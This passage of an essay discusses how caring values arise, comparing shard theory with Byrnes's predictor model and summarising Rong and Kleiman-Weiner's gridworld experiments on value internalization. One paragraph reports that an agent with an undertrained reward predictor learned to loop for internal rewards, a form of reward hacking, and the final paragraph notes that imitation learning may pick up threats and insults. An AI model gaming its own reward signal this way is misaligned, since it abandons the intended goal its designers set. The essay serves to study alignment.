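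Another reader distinguished two things a proxy might do. It might help the brain identify a learned concept, which other built-in circuits can then use. Byrnes's predictors are closer to this. Or it might only produce rewards, in which case the brain learns whatever concepts help it get more of them, which is closer to shard theory. The difference could affect what a person ends up valuing. Care can attach to people in general in the first case, but in the second it attaches to whatever happened to come before a reward, which might be one friend or an evening of telling jokes.

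Another objection is that evolution built circuits for bodily states such as fear and hunger long before the cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting those states, its concepts will be connected to them from the start. For example, merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can cause fear. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that genes can influence abstract concepts in this way.

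### Learners without such a reward

Turner and Byrnes both think that caring about people starts with a reward triggered by something about people, such as a face or a friend's apparent pleasure. Ordinary AI training doesn't include such a reward by default. The networks trained on children's video didn't have one, and neither does a model that only learns to predict the next word. Such a model could therefore have an excellent concept of a human and be indifferent to humans.

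Designers could try to add such a reward to an AI system, which is partly why Byrnes studies the human version. They wouldn't want to copy it exactly, since it can produce spite and a teddy bear can set it off. They would also have to make sure it responded to humans, because an AI system's own kind would be other AI systems.

But a system might learn to care by imitating people, without a built-in reward. The people whose writing it learns from already care about one another and have written a lot of advice, apologies and words of comfort. To predict this writing well, the system has to learn what a caring person would say or do next. If it then acts as such a person would, it may treat people well. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) gives this idea some support by listing demonstration and instruction among the ways people pass on values. It also mentions work by Colas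 and colleagues, whose system learned from a partner's language to imagine new goals for itself.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's own experiments tested direct feedback, which is closer to how companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. A simulated agent moved around a grid of 25 squares. It lost 0.045 points for each step forward, and a simulated carer gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 rounds, the carer left. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square, because it now only lost points by moving. Another agent had trained a second network to predict the carer's rewards, and it used those predictions as its own rewards once the carer had gone. It kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose carer had stayed.

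In another version, the carer rewarded the agent when a different player reached a goal, which the agent could make possible by moving a boulder. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that the agent internalised this helpful behaviour as well. But when the second network had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent learned to go round in loops that earned it internal rewards, and it reached the green square less often.

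These experiments show that an agent can keep pursuing a goal it learned from someone else after that person has left, even if it has no built-in detector of faces or voices. But the researchers designed the agent to want the carer's rewards, so its helpfulness still began with a reward from somebody else. It's also doubtful that this counts as caring, because the agent might have valued the other player's arrival at the goal and nothing else about that player.

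Imitation would avoid the need for a carer's rewards. But people also write threats, insults and gloating messages, and a system scored only on accuracy has to learn to predict those too. How it treats people would depend on which writers it imitates and in what situations.
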